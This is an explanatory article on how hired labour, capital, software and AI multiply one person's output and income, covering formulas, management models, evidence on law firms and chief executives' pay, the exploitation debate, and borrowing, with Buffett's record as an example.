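# Leverage and individual returns: how labour, capital, software and AI multiply what one person produces

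## What leverage means and how it is measured

In economics and business writing, leverage is anything that lets one person's work or decisions produce far more than that person could alone. It can come from hired workers, money, software, recordings and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Writers use the idea mainly to explain why some people earn thousands of times as much as others without working thousands of times as many hours.

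The cleanest figures are for pay from employers. According to the Social Security Administration's *Wage Statistics for 2022*, 227 people in the United States were paid $50 million or more that year. They averaged $99.9 million, about 2,445 times the median of $40,847. Some of the gap comes from hours, since the median includes people who worked part-time or for part of the year. But their average was still about 1,600 times the $62,088 that Fortune (2026) gives for the average American worker. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time job takes around 2,000 of them, so even someone who worked every hour of the year would work only about 4.4 times as much as a full-time employee.

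Wages leave out dividends, capital gains and the profits of people who own their businesses. Tax returns include them. York and Kraschel, in *Summary of the Latest Federal Income Tax Data, Tax Year 2023*, count 1,531 returns with income above $78.6 million, against a midpoint of $53,801 for all returns, a ratio of at least 1,460. (A return can cover a married couple, and a single year can include the sale of a company that took decades to build.)

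Most chief executives, the usual example in newspapers, rank lower. KSL's *Median pay for CEOs up nearly 6% in 2025* reports an Associated Press survey of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, which found a typical pay package of $17.7 million for 2025. That is about 200 times the median employee's $89,744. Elon Musk's 2025 award from Tesla was far larger, valued at $132.3 billion by the Associated Press and $158 billion by Fortune. But it consists entirely of stock that depends on meeting targets, so it is not yet income in the sense used in the wage and tax figures.

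### The income formula

A person's income splits into three factors:

income = output alone × multiplier × share kept

A person's output alone is the value of what they would produce in a year without other people's labour or money, and without software or AI doing part of the work. The multiplier is their output with that help divided by their output alone. The share kept is the part of the multiplied output that the person receives after paying everyone else.

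The formula is true by definition, because the intermediate quantities cancel and leave income on both sides. It therefore cannot be evidence for any theory of who gets rich. It helps separate questions that people tend to confuse, above all how much more a person can get done and who ends up with the money.

Take a consultant who bills 1,500 hours a year at $200 an hour, which makes $300,000. The consultant then hires ten employees, each of whom bills the same hours at the same rate and costs $150 an hour. Each employee brings in $300,000, costs $225,000 and leaves $75,000, so the ten together add $750,000. The firm's billings are now $3.3 million, 11 times what the consultant billed alone. The consultant's income is $1.05 million, about 32% of billings:

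$300,000 × 11 × 0.318 ≈ $1.05 million

Output rose elevenfold and income rose three-and-a-half-fold. How much income rises with output depends heavily on what the employees cost, as a comparison of the same firm at four wage levels shows.

| Cost of an employee, per hour | Multiplier | Ten employees add | Consultant's income | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 | 11 | $750,000 | $1,050,000 | 32% |
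| $180 | 11 | $300,000 | $600,000 | 18% |
| $200 | 11 | $0 | $300,000 | 9% |
| $210 | 11 | −$150,000 | $150,000 | 5% |

In the third row, the consultant runs a firm of eleven people and earns exactly what a consultant with no staff would earn. A large multiplier can therefore come with no private gain, or with a loss, as in the last row.

The example is unrealistically favourable to the consultant because it assumes that directing ten people takes no time. If it took 500 hours a year, billings would drop by $100,000, the multiplier would be 10.7 and income would be $950,000. The example also credits the consultant with $3 million of billings that ten other people earned. Including those billings is fine for measuring how much work the consultant directs, but it does not establish that the consultant caused them. If the ten would have billed nearly as much at another firm, the consultant's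 contribution is much smaller than the multiplier suggests.

In most workplaces the calculation is harder still, because there is no hourly bill for each person. Paul Graham's essay *How to Make Wealth* (2004) gives the example of a large company that sells a consumer gadget. Engineers make it reliable, designers make the case attractive, marketers persuade people to buy it, and earlier products gave the company its reputation, so nobody can say how much of the sales each group produced. For some products, such as a microprocessor or a passenger aircraft, one person working alone would produce nothing, which leaves the multiplier undefined. The formula works best for jobs that a person could plausibly do alone on a small scale, such as consulting, programming, writing and shopkeeping.

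### Three meanings of one word

Leverage can mean multiplying what one person produces, but in finance it means buying assets with borrowed money. Analysts usually measure financial leverage as debt divided by the owner's own money. Suppose a buyer puts $100,000 into a $500,000 building and borrows the other $400,000, a ratio of 4. Before interest, a 10% change in the building's value gains or loses the buyer $50,000, half the original stake. Borrowing is one way to increase what a person controls, but a person can also control a lot of money without debt. A fund manager who invests $1 billion of clients' money without borrowing has no financial leverage.

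In negotiation, leverage means the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose by refusing, which is more clearly called bargaining power. Graham uses the word both ways in a single essay, mostly about decisions with large effects. In discussing the contract under which Microsoft supplied the DOS operating system for IBM's personal computer, Graham writes that Microsoft "had little leverage over IBM". Microsoft was a minor supplier at the time, and IBM could have bought an operating system elsewhere. According to Graham, Microsoft would have signed even if IBM had insisted on an exclusive licence. IBM did not insist, and Microsoft ended up in control of the PC standard.

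In the formula, bargaining power affects the share kept. If IBM had demanded exclusivity, Microsoft's programmers would have written the same software, but Microsoft would have kept much less of the software's value.

### Where the popular doctrine came from

The metaphor goes back to Archimedes, the Greek mathematician of the third century BC. NYU's online collection on Archimedes takes the line "Give me a place to stand on, and I can move the earth" from Pappus of Alexandria, who wrote around AD 340. Later authors used the lever as a figure for anything that moves people. NYU's *The Lever*, a set of such quotations, includes Thomas Jefferson on public opinion and an 1887 piece by Mark Twain, who objected that moving the earth "would never have paid working expenses, let alone dividends". As Twain's objection suggests, the metaphor leaves out how much of the gain a person keeps. It also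 misleads about output. A physical lever multiplies force, but whoever pushes the long end has to push it proportionally further, so no extra work comes out. Economic leverage does yield extra output, because other people's hours, money or machines go into it.

Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, turned the figure of speech into a rule for managers. Grove (1983), in *High Output Management*, treated a manager's output as the output of the whole organisation under that manager's control or influence, and wrote it as a sum:

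managerial output = L₁ × A₁ + L₂ × A₂ + …

Each A is an activity the manager performs, and each L is the leverage of that activity, meaning the output it generates. Leverage here is a property of an activity, not of a person, so managers can produce more by working faster, by getting more out of each activity, or by replacing low-leverage activities with high-leverage ones. Grove found that leverage is high when a manager affects many people at once, when a brief action has a long effect, and when one person supplies knowledge that a large group needs. One of his examples is a finance manager at Intel who shapes the work of perhaps two hundred people by deciding in advance what information each stage of the annual plan requires, a task that is far less useful if done late.

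In *Andy*, a foreword to Grove's book, the investor Ben Horowitz (2015) takes Grove's view to mean that a manager who understands the product better than anyone else in the company has contributed nothing until that knowledge reaches the team. This is sound advice on how to spend a working day, but as a measure of output it counts the same work several times, because a team's work is included in the totals of its own manager, the manager above, and any neighbouring manager who influences it.

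Graham argued that a person needs both measurement and leverage to get rich by working. Measurement means the results are visible enough for someone to pay for them, and leverage means the person's decisions have a big effect. Pieceworkers in a sweatshop have only measurement, so working faster might double or triple their earnings at most. The lead actor in a film has both, because the film's takings are public and the performance can greatly raise or lower them. A startup gives ordinary people something similar. It is small, so its revenue is a fair guide to what each member contributes, and it develops new technology, whose value grows with every person who uses it.

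Graham also calculates in the essay that a good programmer could be 36 times as productive in a startup as in a corporate job. He multiplies twice the hours by three times the concentration, a factor of two for having no bad manager, and a factor of three for ability that the job did not use. He does not defend the exact number. All four factors raise only the output term of the formula. Even this extreme case, with no leisure and some danger to health, gives a figure nearly 70 times smaller than the 2,445 in the wage data, and the rest has to come from the multiplier and the share kept.

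The version most people now repeat comes from Naval Ravikant, an investor and co-founder of the startup platform AngelList who publishes as Naval. It began as a Twitter thread on 31 May 2018, which Lindzon reproduces in *How to Get Rich (Without Getting Lucky)*, and continued in podcasts the next year. *Labor and Capital Are Old Leverage* (Naval, 2019) starts with labour. One person directing ten others can move far more rocks than one person alone. Naval thinks labour is the worst form of leverage because people are hard to manage and everyone competes to lead them. Capital is the next oldest form and is easier to increase, since managing more money is simpler than managing more people. *Product and Media are New Leverage* (Naval, 2019) describes the newest form, code and media, as "products that have no marginal cost of replication", meaning that producing one more copy costs nothing. A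 lecturer in a hall reaches a few hundred people, whereas a podcast costs about the same to make for a hundred listeners or a million.

Naval also sorted the forms of leverage by whether they need someone's consent. In tweets that Mathews collects in *How to Get Rich Without Getting Lucky*, Naval calls capital and labor "permissioned leverage", because an investor has to hand over the money and workers have to agree to follow. He concludes in *Embrace Accountability to Get Leverage* that anyone who wants either must first build credibility by taking risks under their own name. Code and media don't need anyone's consent, since anyone with a laptop can publish.

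The distinction between leverage that needs permission and leverage that doesn't is useful, but it covers only who may start, not who gets paid. App developers depend on Apple, whose system Naval concedes is slightly closed, and every competitor can also use leverage that needs nobody's permission. Naval and Graham also disagree about luck. Naval wants a method that would make a person wealthy in 999 of 1,000 parallel universes. Graham thinks that founders who are thirty times as productive get paid between zero and a thousand times as much, with a median of probably zero. Graham's assumption is safer, because interviews about getting rich leave out the founders who failed.

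### Private return and value to society

The private return is what the person at the centre receives, while value to society is everything that everyone gains, minus what anyone loses. A high income therefore doesn't show whether anyone else is better off. Suppose the consultant's clients think each hour of advice is worth $260 and pay $200 for it. Over 16,500 billed hours the clients gain $990,000, almost as much as the consultant earns, and none of that gain appears in the consultant's income. But if an equally good rival would otherwise have supplied half of those hours at the same price, the clients would have had half of that gain anyway.

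The gap can be far wider. Graham gives penicillin and FreeBSD, a free operating system that Yahoo ran on its servers, as examples of wealth that its makers gave away. He also lists monopoly, fraud, graft, lobbying, inheritance and chance among the ways to get money without creating wealth, and suspects that most of the greatest fortunes involved several of the ways on his list. Naval's *How to Get Rich* (2019) describes wealth creation as a game in which everyone can win, but excludes monopolies, crony capitalism and "mispriced externalities", meaning costs such as pollution that fall on outsiders. These exclusions are large enough to make the claim nearly true by definition, and whether a particular fortune qualifies depends on evidence about prices, rivals and harm.

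Leverage multiplies mistakes as well. Grove called this negative leverage and gave the example of an Intel marketing engineer who sets prices too high, so hundreds of salespeople cannot win business however hard they try.

### Four views on AI

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, are hard to classify as labour, capital or code, because people direct them like staff, pay for them by use and run as many copies as they can afford. Naval discussed the subject in a February 2026 conversation, according to Xie's *Leverage, Specific Knowledge, and Judgment*. By then there were four main positions on what AI does to one person's leverage. Some founders and investors hold that one person can now do a firm's work, which would mean a high multiplier with hardly any payroll. Sceptics reply that rivals have the same tools, so competition will push prices down and remove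 the gain. Others think the gain depends on skill, but disagree about whether experts or beginners gain more. And some economists expect most of the gain to go to owners of capital and to large firms, which already have the computers, data and customers.

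## Hired labour: how directing others multiplies one person's output

In the consulting example, each employee billed the same hours at the same rate whoever ran the firm, so the consultant's ability did not affect what the staff produced. Economists who study management usually assume instead that people produce more under a better boss. If that is true, a slightly better manager can earn far more than a slightly worse one.

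### How a little talent becomes a lot of income

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, began with a population of people who differ in managerial talent. He then worked out who would manage, who would be an employee, and how many workers each manager would have. A version with labour alone is enough to show the mechanism. A manager of talent z who employs n workers at a wage w earns

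profit = z·n^θ − w·n

The first term is the value of the output and the second is the payroll. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1, so each extra worker adds less than the one before, because one manager's attention has to stretch over more people. The manager does best by hiring until the last worker adds exactly one wage:

θ·z·n^(θ−1) = w, which gives n = (θz/w)^(1/(1−θ))

Putting this n back into the first formula gives

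profit = (1−θ)·(θ/w)^(θ/(1−θ))·z^(1/(1−θ))

Everything except talent, z, is the same for all managers, so profit rises with talent to the power 1/(1−θ). With θ = 0.8 the power is 5, and a manager with 10% more talent earns 61% more (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61). This gain rises steeply with θ, from 21% at θ = 0.5 to 159% at θ = 0.9.

Suppose the wage is $50,000, θ is 0.8 and a manager's talent makes ten workers the most profitable number to hire. They produce $625,000, of which $500,000 goes to wages and $125,000 to the manager. Under a manager with 10% more talent, the same ten people produce $687,500. Each worker still earns $50,000, so the extra $62,500 all goes to the manager, whose profit is 50% higher. Hiring about six more workers raises the profit to $201,000, 61% more than the first manager's. Most of that gain comes from the thin margin, because when the manager keeps only a fifth of output, a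 small percentage rise in output at fixed wages is a large percentage rise in profit.

The model fits small firms badly. At θ = 0.8, a person with fewer than four workers would earn more as an employee, so firms with one to three employees shouldn't exist, but a great many do. The model also implies that a manager's income rises in proportion to firm size. Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, find that chief executives' pay rises with about the cube root of firm size, so a firm eight times as large pays its chief executive roughly twice as much. One reason may be that Lucas's manager keeps whatever is left after wages, while most chief executives are themselves employees.

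Lucas's firms have a boss and workers, with no layers of management between them. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, added a chain of command, in which a top manager's ability affects the next layer down, which affects the one below it, and so on to the bottom. Suppose employees produce $200,000 each and a good decision at the top makes all of them 1% more productive. The decision is worth $20,000 a year in a firm of ten people and $20 million in a firm of 10,000. Large firms can therefore pay very large sums for the best managers, and incomes and firm sizes end up much more unequal than ability. According to Gabaix and Landier, Rosen's model can fit any relation between pay and firm size, which makes it easier to reconcile with the data than Lucas's but harder to refute.

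### Experts who answer questions

Neither model explains what a boss does to make other people more productive. The economist Luis Garicano proposed in 2000 that bosses answer questions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) clearly explains his theory, known as a knowledge hierarchy, and extends it to AI.

Workers solve the problems they know how to solve. An expert could solve more of them, but can't put that knowledge in a manual, because much of it comes from experience and is hard to state as rules. No one can tell in advance which problems will need the expert, either. So workers try each problem first and pass on only the ones they can't solve, which saves the expert's time for those. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his own job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

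The expert's time sets the size of the team. Suppose each worker takes on one problem per period and solves a share q of them alone. A team of n workers then sends up n(1−q) questions. If each question takes the expert h periods, and the expert has one period to give, then

h·(1−q)·n = 1, which gives n = 1/(h(1−q))

This n is the span of control, the number of people one person can effectively direct. With h = 0.1, one person can direct 25 workers who solve 60% of problems alone, or 50 workers who solve 80% alone.

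The expert is not worth twice as much with the better workers, as we can calculate for an expert who can solve 95% of all problems.

| | Workers solve 60% alone | Workers solve 80% alone |
|---|---|---|
| Span of control | 25 | 50 |
| Questions the expert answers | 10 | 10 |
| Problems solved by the team | 23.75 | 47.5 |
| Problems solved if everyone worked alone | 15.95 | 40.95 |
| Gain from working as a team | 7.8 | 6.55 |

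The expert's multiplier doubles from 25 to 50, but the gain from working together falls slightly, because the expert still answers ten questions and the better workers' questions are harder. Answering questions faster helps much more. If h drops to 0.05 while the workers still solve 60% alone, the span again rises to 50, and the gain more than doubles, to 16.55.

In Garicano and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg's (2006) model, people with different amounts of knowledge choose among working for someone, working alone and running a team. The most knowledgeable people run teams, and the most knowledgeable managers hire the most knowledgeable workers. An expert who can solve 85% of problems is little help to workers who can already solve 80%, because three-quarters of the problems they can't solve are too hard for the expert too. An expert who can solve 95% can solve three-quarters of those problems.

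### What hierarchy adds in law firms

Law firms suit this theory unusually well. Partners own the firm, associates are salaried lawyers, and most of the work is solving clients' problems. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) uses confidential 1992 US Census of Services records on revenue, pay and the number of partners and associates at 9,283 law offices.

Offices with associates took in $247,000 per lawyer and offices without them $142,000, but this comparison is misleading because better lawyers are also more likely to have associates. Garicano and Hubbard instead inferred the value of an associate from partners' hiring decisions. They wrote the output of a partner with n associates as v·(n+1)^θ, where v is what the partner would produce alone and θ plays much the same role as in Lucas's formula. If θ is 1, working together wastes no time, and if it is close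 to 0, an associate adds very little. A partner who hires sensibly stops when the next associate would cost as much as they add, which is θ times the average revenue per lawyer. Dividing the cost of one more associate, including support staff and office space, by that average therefore gives an estimate of θ.

For general practice, the estimated exponent was 0.71. Two to the power 0.71 is 1.64, so a first associate increases the time a firm spends applying the partner's knowledge by about 64%. Explaining, waiting and checking take up the other 36%.

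Garicano and Hubbard then asked what the same lawyers would have produced, with the same clients, if each had worked through a typical mix of the office's cases with no help. Revenue per lawyer would have been at most $175,000, against the actual $227,000, so hierarchy raised output by at least 30%. With no time lost to coordination, revenue per lawyer would have been about $280,000, so the firms were getting roughly half of the possible gain. The 30% estimate rose only to 40% when they assumed that attracting better associates cost partners ten times as much as the data suggested.

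The estimated gain of around 30% may not be a minimum, though. Garicano and Hubbard acknowledge that if hierarchies vanished, clients would take simple matters to junior lawyers and difficult ones to experts, which would recover part of the loss. The estimate also assumes that partners hire for profit, so it is less reliable if firms take on extra associates for prestige or to groom future partners. It is still the best available figure for what directing other people adds in a profession where everyone could work alone.

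Partners kept little of the extra revenue from having associates, because most of it went to associates' salaries, support staff and rent. The median partner with associates earned $167,000 and would have earned at most $148,000 without them, a gain of at least 13%. At the 95th percentile of these partners, the gain was at least 50%. Among all lawyers, hierarchy left median earnings unchanged but raised the ratio of 95th-percentile to median earnings from 3.7 to 4.8. Lawyers whose clients were mostly private individuals gained almost nothing from hierarchy.

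### What limits the lever

How much a lawyer gains from hiring an associate depends on communication. In offices that handled only corporate law, θ was about 0.87, so a first associate added 83% to productive time. For lawyers who represented injured people, θ was about 0.50 and an associate added only 41%. Garicano and Hubbard suggest that legal work is hard to delegate because each new problem takes time to explain. *Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2018) found that coordination costs in law offices fell between 1977 and 1992 as lawyers' earnings became more unequal, which the theory predicts when asking questions takes less time. Garicano and Hubbard (2007) also found more associates per partner in larger markets, where lawyers can specialise more narrowly and so have deeper knowledge to pass on.

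However many people a manager can afford to hire, the manager's own time limits how much direction each one gets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The megamanager era*, puts the average American manager at 12 direct reports, nearly double the figure for 2013. In a 40-hour week, that leaves at most 3 hours and 20 minutes for each person. Meta has set up an applied AI engineering division with 50 employees per manager, which leaves at most 48 minutes. Teams this large are feasible if the staff rarely need help, but coaching is likely to suffer, and beginners need it most.

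Managers also have to check that people are working, and working well, which the basic span formula leaves out. Suppose a manager spends 48 minutes a week, or 2% of working time, checking each person. In the example with better workers, answering each person's questions already took 2% of the manager's time, so the total becomes 4% and the span falls from 50 to 25. The same calculation applies to how many AI agents one person can supervise. Employers can check less if they pay by results, or pay above the going rate so that people are afraid to lose the job, but either method reduces the share that the employer keeps.

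Larger firms overcome the limit on one person's time by adding layers of managers, but some output is lost at each layer. Suppose every manager directs ten people, everyone earns $60,000, and a front-line worker would produce $100,000 of output if instructions always arrived intact. Each step down the chain reduces that output by 10%.

| Front-line workers | Managers below the owner | Output per worker | Owner's profit |
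|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | $90,000 | $300,000 |
| 100 | 10 | $81,000 | $1.5 million |
| 1,000 | 110 | $72,900 | $6.3 million |
| 10,000 | 1,110 | $65,610 | −$10.5 million |

The first three firms show why owners want to grow even as quality slips, because a smaller margin on ten times as many people is still more money. The fourth shows why they can't grow forever. The percentages are invented, and real firms lose much less at each step, or none could employ a million people. Larger firms spend heavily on written procedures, training and audits to limit this loss.

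### Whether chief executives earn their pay

Large firms pay their chief executives more than small firms do, but economists disagree about whether the firms are paying for talent or the executives are in effect setting their own pay.

Gabaix and Landier's explanation follows Rosen's. If an executive's ability raises a firm's value by some percentage, the same ability is worth more dollars in a larger firm, so the largest firms outbid the others for the most able people. With the exponents they estimated,

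pay ∝ (value of a typical large firm)^(2/3) × (value of the executive's own firm)^(1/3)

The typical large firm in the formula is the 250th largest in the country. Under the formula, a firm that grows sixfold while the rest stand still should pay its chief executive about 1.8 times as much. If all firms grow sixfold, pay should also rise sixfold, because every rival can afford to bid more for the same people. Between 1980 and 2003, the 500 largest US firms became about six times as valuable after inflation, and chief executives' pay rose about sixfold.

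The theory requires only tiny differences in talent. Gabaix and Landier calculated that if the 250th-largest firm could replace its chief executive with the best one in the country for a year, at no extra cost, its value would rise by 0.016%, or $4 million for a firm worth $25 billion. The best executive would still earn more than six times as much as the 250th, simply because the best one runs a much larger firm.

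The theory also held up in years the original study did not cover. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that firms' value fell by 17% and CEO pay by 28% from 2007 to 2009, and that value rose by 19% and pay by 22% from 2009 to 2011.

The weak point is that Gabaix and Landier inferred the talent gap from pay. They reason that if a better executive were worth more than the extra salary, the firm would hire them, so the salary must reflect what the executive adds. This holds only if boards bargain hard for shareholders, and Bebchuk and Fried (2003) argue in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem* that boards do not.

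Their argument starts with how directors keep their seats. Shareholders rarely have more than one list of candidates to vote on, and the chief executive has a large say in who is on it. In 2001, directors at the 200 largest US companies received $152,626 on average, and most owned few shares, so a director who quarrelled over the chief executive's pay had a good deal to lose and little to gain. On this view, pay is restrained mainly by the fear of public outrage, which gives executives a reason to hide some of it. WorldCom, the telecoms company that later collapsed in an accounting scandal, lent its chief executive more than $400 million at 2.15% interest when he would have paid over 5% elsewhere. On the full sum, the discount was worth at least $11 million a year to him, and none of it appeared in the company's pay tables.

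Bebchuk and Fried also collect studies showing that pay is higher where boards are weaker. Chief executives who also chaired the board earned 20% to 40% more. Doubling the largest outside shareholder's stake was associated with a 12% to 14% fall in pay other than salary. In 2001, only about 5% of the 250 largest US firms used stock options that screened out any of the gains from a rising market. Executives at most of the others could therefore profit from a boom they had not caused, although companies said that they granted options to reward performance.

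Some of this evidence could have another explanation, since a board might make an unusually able executive its chair and also pay that person more. Core, Guay and Thomas, in *Is US CEO Compensation Inefficient*, accept that powerful executives are paid more but argue that boards may still write the best contract available given that power. Gabaix and Landier doubt that power can explain much of the rise in pay. In their data, a large worsening in a firm's governance, as measured by an index of takeover defences and shareholder rights, was associated with only 11.4% more pay, though they concede that the index is crude. If skimming explained the whole increase since 1980, the average chief executive would be taking about 80% of their pay from shareholders.

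Bebchuk and Fried attribute the rise in executive pay in the 1990s to investors' enthusiasm for stock options, which executives used to get options without giving up salary, and to a booming market that made large awards easy to justify. They never claimed that executives became much more powerful in that decade. Their theory of power therefore mainly explains who gets paid more than others at similar firms, and in what form, and firm size could still explain average pay.

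Firm size doesn't explain executive pay in earlier decades, however. Frydman and Saks (2010), in *Executive Compensation*, combined hand-collected pay records with later databases to track the top three officers at 101 large US companies from 1936 to 2005. Median pay barely moved from the late 1940s to the 1970s, although the firms grew considerably. Frydman and Saks add that governance doesn't seem to have been stronger in those years, which is hard to reconcile with the power theory as well. Gabaix and Landier accept that their model doesn't fit the period and suggest, among other possibilities, that firms then promoted from within and seldom hired one another's executives. If that is right, chief executives had the same leverage in 1960 as later but much less bargaining power, so they kept a smaller share of what they produced.

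The two explanations can also work together. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if one firm in ten decides to pay double what similar firms pay, competition roughly doubles pay at all of them. A few weak boards could therefore raise the market price that careful boards have to pay. This result comes from a calibrated model and nobody has observed it directly, but it means that executive pay could be set by a market and still reflect executives' influence over some boards.

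The best direct evidence on how much executives keep of the value they add comes from *What Death Can Tell*, which used the change in a company's share price when a top executive died suddenly to measure what investors had expected that person to contribute. Executives whose contributions investors valued more were also better paid, which supports the talent view. Chief executives appeared to keep about 65% of the extra value they brought, a very high share for an employee and one that would be hard to explain if their pay were nothing but skimming.

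Talent and firm size probably explain most of the average level of chief executives' pay since the 1970s, and power explains a good part of the differences between similar firms. But even if Gabaix and Landier are entirely right, their account explains why firms pay executives so much without showing that executives deserve it. The market value of large firms rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, and chief executives' pay rose just as much, but the firms' earnings grew only about 2.5 times. The rest of the rise in market value came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings.

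### The exploitation objection

In *Capital* (1867), Karl Marx argued that the employer's gain comes from workers' unpaid labour rather than from managers' skill. In his account, workers sell their capacity to work for a day at a price that covers roughly what they need to live. They can produce that much value in part of the day, and the employer keeps what they produce in the rest. At the consulting firm, an employee who bills $200 an hour and costs $150 covers their own cost in the first six hours of an eight-hour day, and the consultant keeps what they bill in the last two. Marx thought employees accept this because they own nothing they could use to produce on their own, so although they can refuse any particular employer, they have to work for one.

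Marx's calculation assumes that only labour creates new value, an idea most economists reject. In Lucas's model, ten workers produced $62,500 more under a better manager without working any harder, so it's difficult to say that the workers alone created the difference. Equipment raises the same problem. When two people or things are both necessary for an output, you can't split it between them just by asking who made what.

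The American economist John Roemer kept the objection but dropped that theory of value. In *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982), he proposed a test based on ownership. In this test, a group of workers hypothetically leaves the economy with an equal share, per person, of all the property that can change hands, such as machines, land and money. If they would be better off and the people left behind would be worse off, the workers are exploited under capitalism. The test doesn't require measuring hours of labour or depend on whether the boss is kind or works hard.

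Whether the consulting firm's employees are exploited under Roemer's test depends on why clients pay $200 an hour. If clients are paying for the firm's well-known brand and long contracts, employees who took their share of those assets could bill $200 themselves and keep the $50 that now goes to the consultant, so they would be exploited under the test. If clients pay $200 only because the consultant trains the staff and corrects their mistakes, an equal share of the assets wouldn't help the employees, and the consultant's gain is a return to skill. Roemer has a separate category for inequality that comes from skills. If rival firms bid wages up to $200, the consultant's gain disappears whoever owns the brand.

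Defenders of employers reply that both sides gain. Garicano and Hubbard assume this in their calculations, since associates who could earn more alone would presumably leave. Roemer could accept that and still object that the terms are unfair, because even a bad job leaves a person with no savings better off than no job. Employers' defenders compare the job with what the worker could get today, while Roemer compares it with what the worker could get if property were equal.

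Roemer's comparison ignores how the owner came by the property. An heir and a person who saved for twenty years to open a workshop look the same under the test, and fewer people would save if they expected equal shares to be handed out regularly. The comparison is strongest where the property is expensive and the owner did little to create it. A freelance programmer can buy the necessary tools for a few thousand dollars and has a real choice about working for someone else, while a steelworker can't make steel without a mill that costs more than a lifetime of wages.

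## Capital: borrowed money, managed money and investors' money

A person who can't afford a steel mill can still gain control of one with other people's money. They can borrow it, manage it for clients or raise it by selling shares in a company. Borrowers keep everything left after interest but bear nearly all the risk. Fund managers earn fees, and founders who sell shares permanently give up part of the company.

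### Borrowing

A borrower's return depends on the asset, the interest rate and the ratio of debt to the borrower's own money:

return on own money = asset return + (debt ÷ own money) × (asset return − interest rate)

Debt raises the return when the asset earns more than the loan costs and lowers it when the asset earns less. For the building bought with $100,000 of the buyer's own money and $400,000 of debt, 5% interest comes to $20,000 a year. After interest, a 10% gain in the building's value over the year leaves the buyer $30,000, a 30% return, while a 10% loss costs them $70,000, or 70%. A 16% loss would take the full $100,000.

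### Why more borrowing eventually slows growth

An investor can borrow too much even when the asset they buy earns more than the interest rate on average. Suppose an asset is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10% each year, and the interest rate on loans is 5%.

| Debt per $1 of own money | Good year | Bad year | Average return | $100 after one good and one bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +30% | −10% | 10% | $117.00 |
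| $1 | +55% | −25% | 15% | $116.25 |
| $4 | +130% | −70% | 30% | $69.00 |

The average return triples from the top row to the bottom, yet the investor in the bottom row loses 31% over a typical two years. After two years that investor's $100 has four equally likely outcomes, $529, $69, $69 and $9. They average $169, but three of the four are losses. Peters (2009) explains in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* that the average return is taken across investors who together live through every possible history, while a real investor lives through only one. After many years nearly all of these investors are close to ruin, and the average stays high only because a few have been extremely lucky.

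For an asset whose price moves up and down continually, Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, give the long-run growth of the investor's money as

g = r + L·m − L²σ²/2

Here r is the interest rate, m is the asset's expected return above that rate, and σ is its volatility, or how much its return varies from year to year. L is the value of the assets divided by the investor's own money, which equals 1 plus the ratio of debt to own money, so the building's buyer has an L of 5. The gain from borrowing rises in proportion to L, but the last term, the loss from volatility, rises with L². Growth therefore peaks at L = m/σ², and at twice that level the investor's money grows no faster than it would in the bank.

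With m = 5% and σ = 20%, which are roughly the values people assume for a broad share index, growth peaks at L = 1.25 and the benefit is gone at L = 2.5.

| L | Debt per $1 of own money | Growth above the interest rate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 3.0% |
| 1.25 | $0.25 | 3.1% |
| 1.5 | $0.50 | 3.0% |
| 2 | $1 | 2.0% |
| 2.5 | $1.50 | 0% |
| 5 | $4 | −25% |

The best amount of debt adds only about an eighth of a percentage point a year. An asset with the same expected return and half the volatility would have its peak at L = 5, which helps explain why people borrow more against buildings than against shares.

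Peters and Adamou tested the idea on daily prices of the S&P 500 from August 1955 to March 2017. The best L was 1.17 if borrowing and trading cost nothing extra, and 1.00, meaning no debt, with realistic loan rates and trading costs. An investor who kept L at 4.89 or more would have lost everything on 19 October 1987, when the index fell by 20.47% in a day. Sixty-two years is too short for a precise estimate. By their formula the margin of error is about 0.8 either way, so the best L could still be 2. But they also argue that it should be near 1, because if borrowing to buy the whole market reliably paid off, everyone would do it, and share prices and interest rates would rise until it stopped paying. An investor who does well with a lot of debt probably has a special advantage, such as inside knowledge or a tax break.

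The formula applies to people who reinvest everything they have. Peters recalls an example from John Kelly, who worked out the growth-maximising rule for gamblers in 1956: a man whose wife gives him a dollar a week to bet on horses should maximise his average winnings, because losing one week doesn't shrink his stake the next. A young employee who invests a little from each month's salary is in a similar position and can reasonably take more risk than the formula suggests.

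### How much of Warren Buffett's record came from borrowing

Berkshire Hathaway, the company Warren Buffett ran for decades, is the best-studied case of borrowing that worked. In *Buffett's Alpha*, Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen (2018) found that its shares returned 18.6% a year more than US Treasury bills from October 1976 to March 2017, against 7.5% for the stock market. They estimate that Berkshire held on average $1.70 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money.

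An investor who borrowed to the same degree as Buffett and simply bought the market would have earned about 12.7% above Treasury bills. By that calculation, borrowing explains about 5 of the 11 percentage points by which Buffett beat the market, and his choice of investments explains the other 6. But borrowing also magnified the gains from those choices. Without any debt, his investments would have earned about 11% above Treasury bills, beating the market by only 3 or 4 points, and borrowing added nearly 8 more. Both calculations are correct. The two effects multiply each other, so there is no single right way to divide the credit.

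The terms of the borrowing mattered too. About 35% of Berkshire's liabilities were insurance float, the premiums customers pay up front, which an insurer can invest until it has to pay claims. Frazzini and colleagues estimate that the float cost 1.72% a year, about 3 percentage points less than the US government paid on its short-term debt. Policyholders also can't demand their money back when the share price falls. Between June 1998 and February 2000, Berkshire's shares lost 44% while the market gained 32%, and many fund managers would probably not have survived that.

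The growth formula, applied to Berkshire's record, gives a best L of about 5.7, more than three times what Buffett used. But if Berkshire's borrowing was near its average in 1998, its underlying assets lost roughly a quarter of their value in that slump, which would have wiped out anyone with an L of 5.7 and a fixed debt. The formula also needs the average return and volatility, which nobody knew for Berkshire in 1976.

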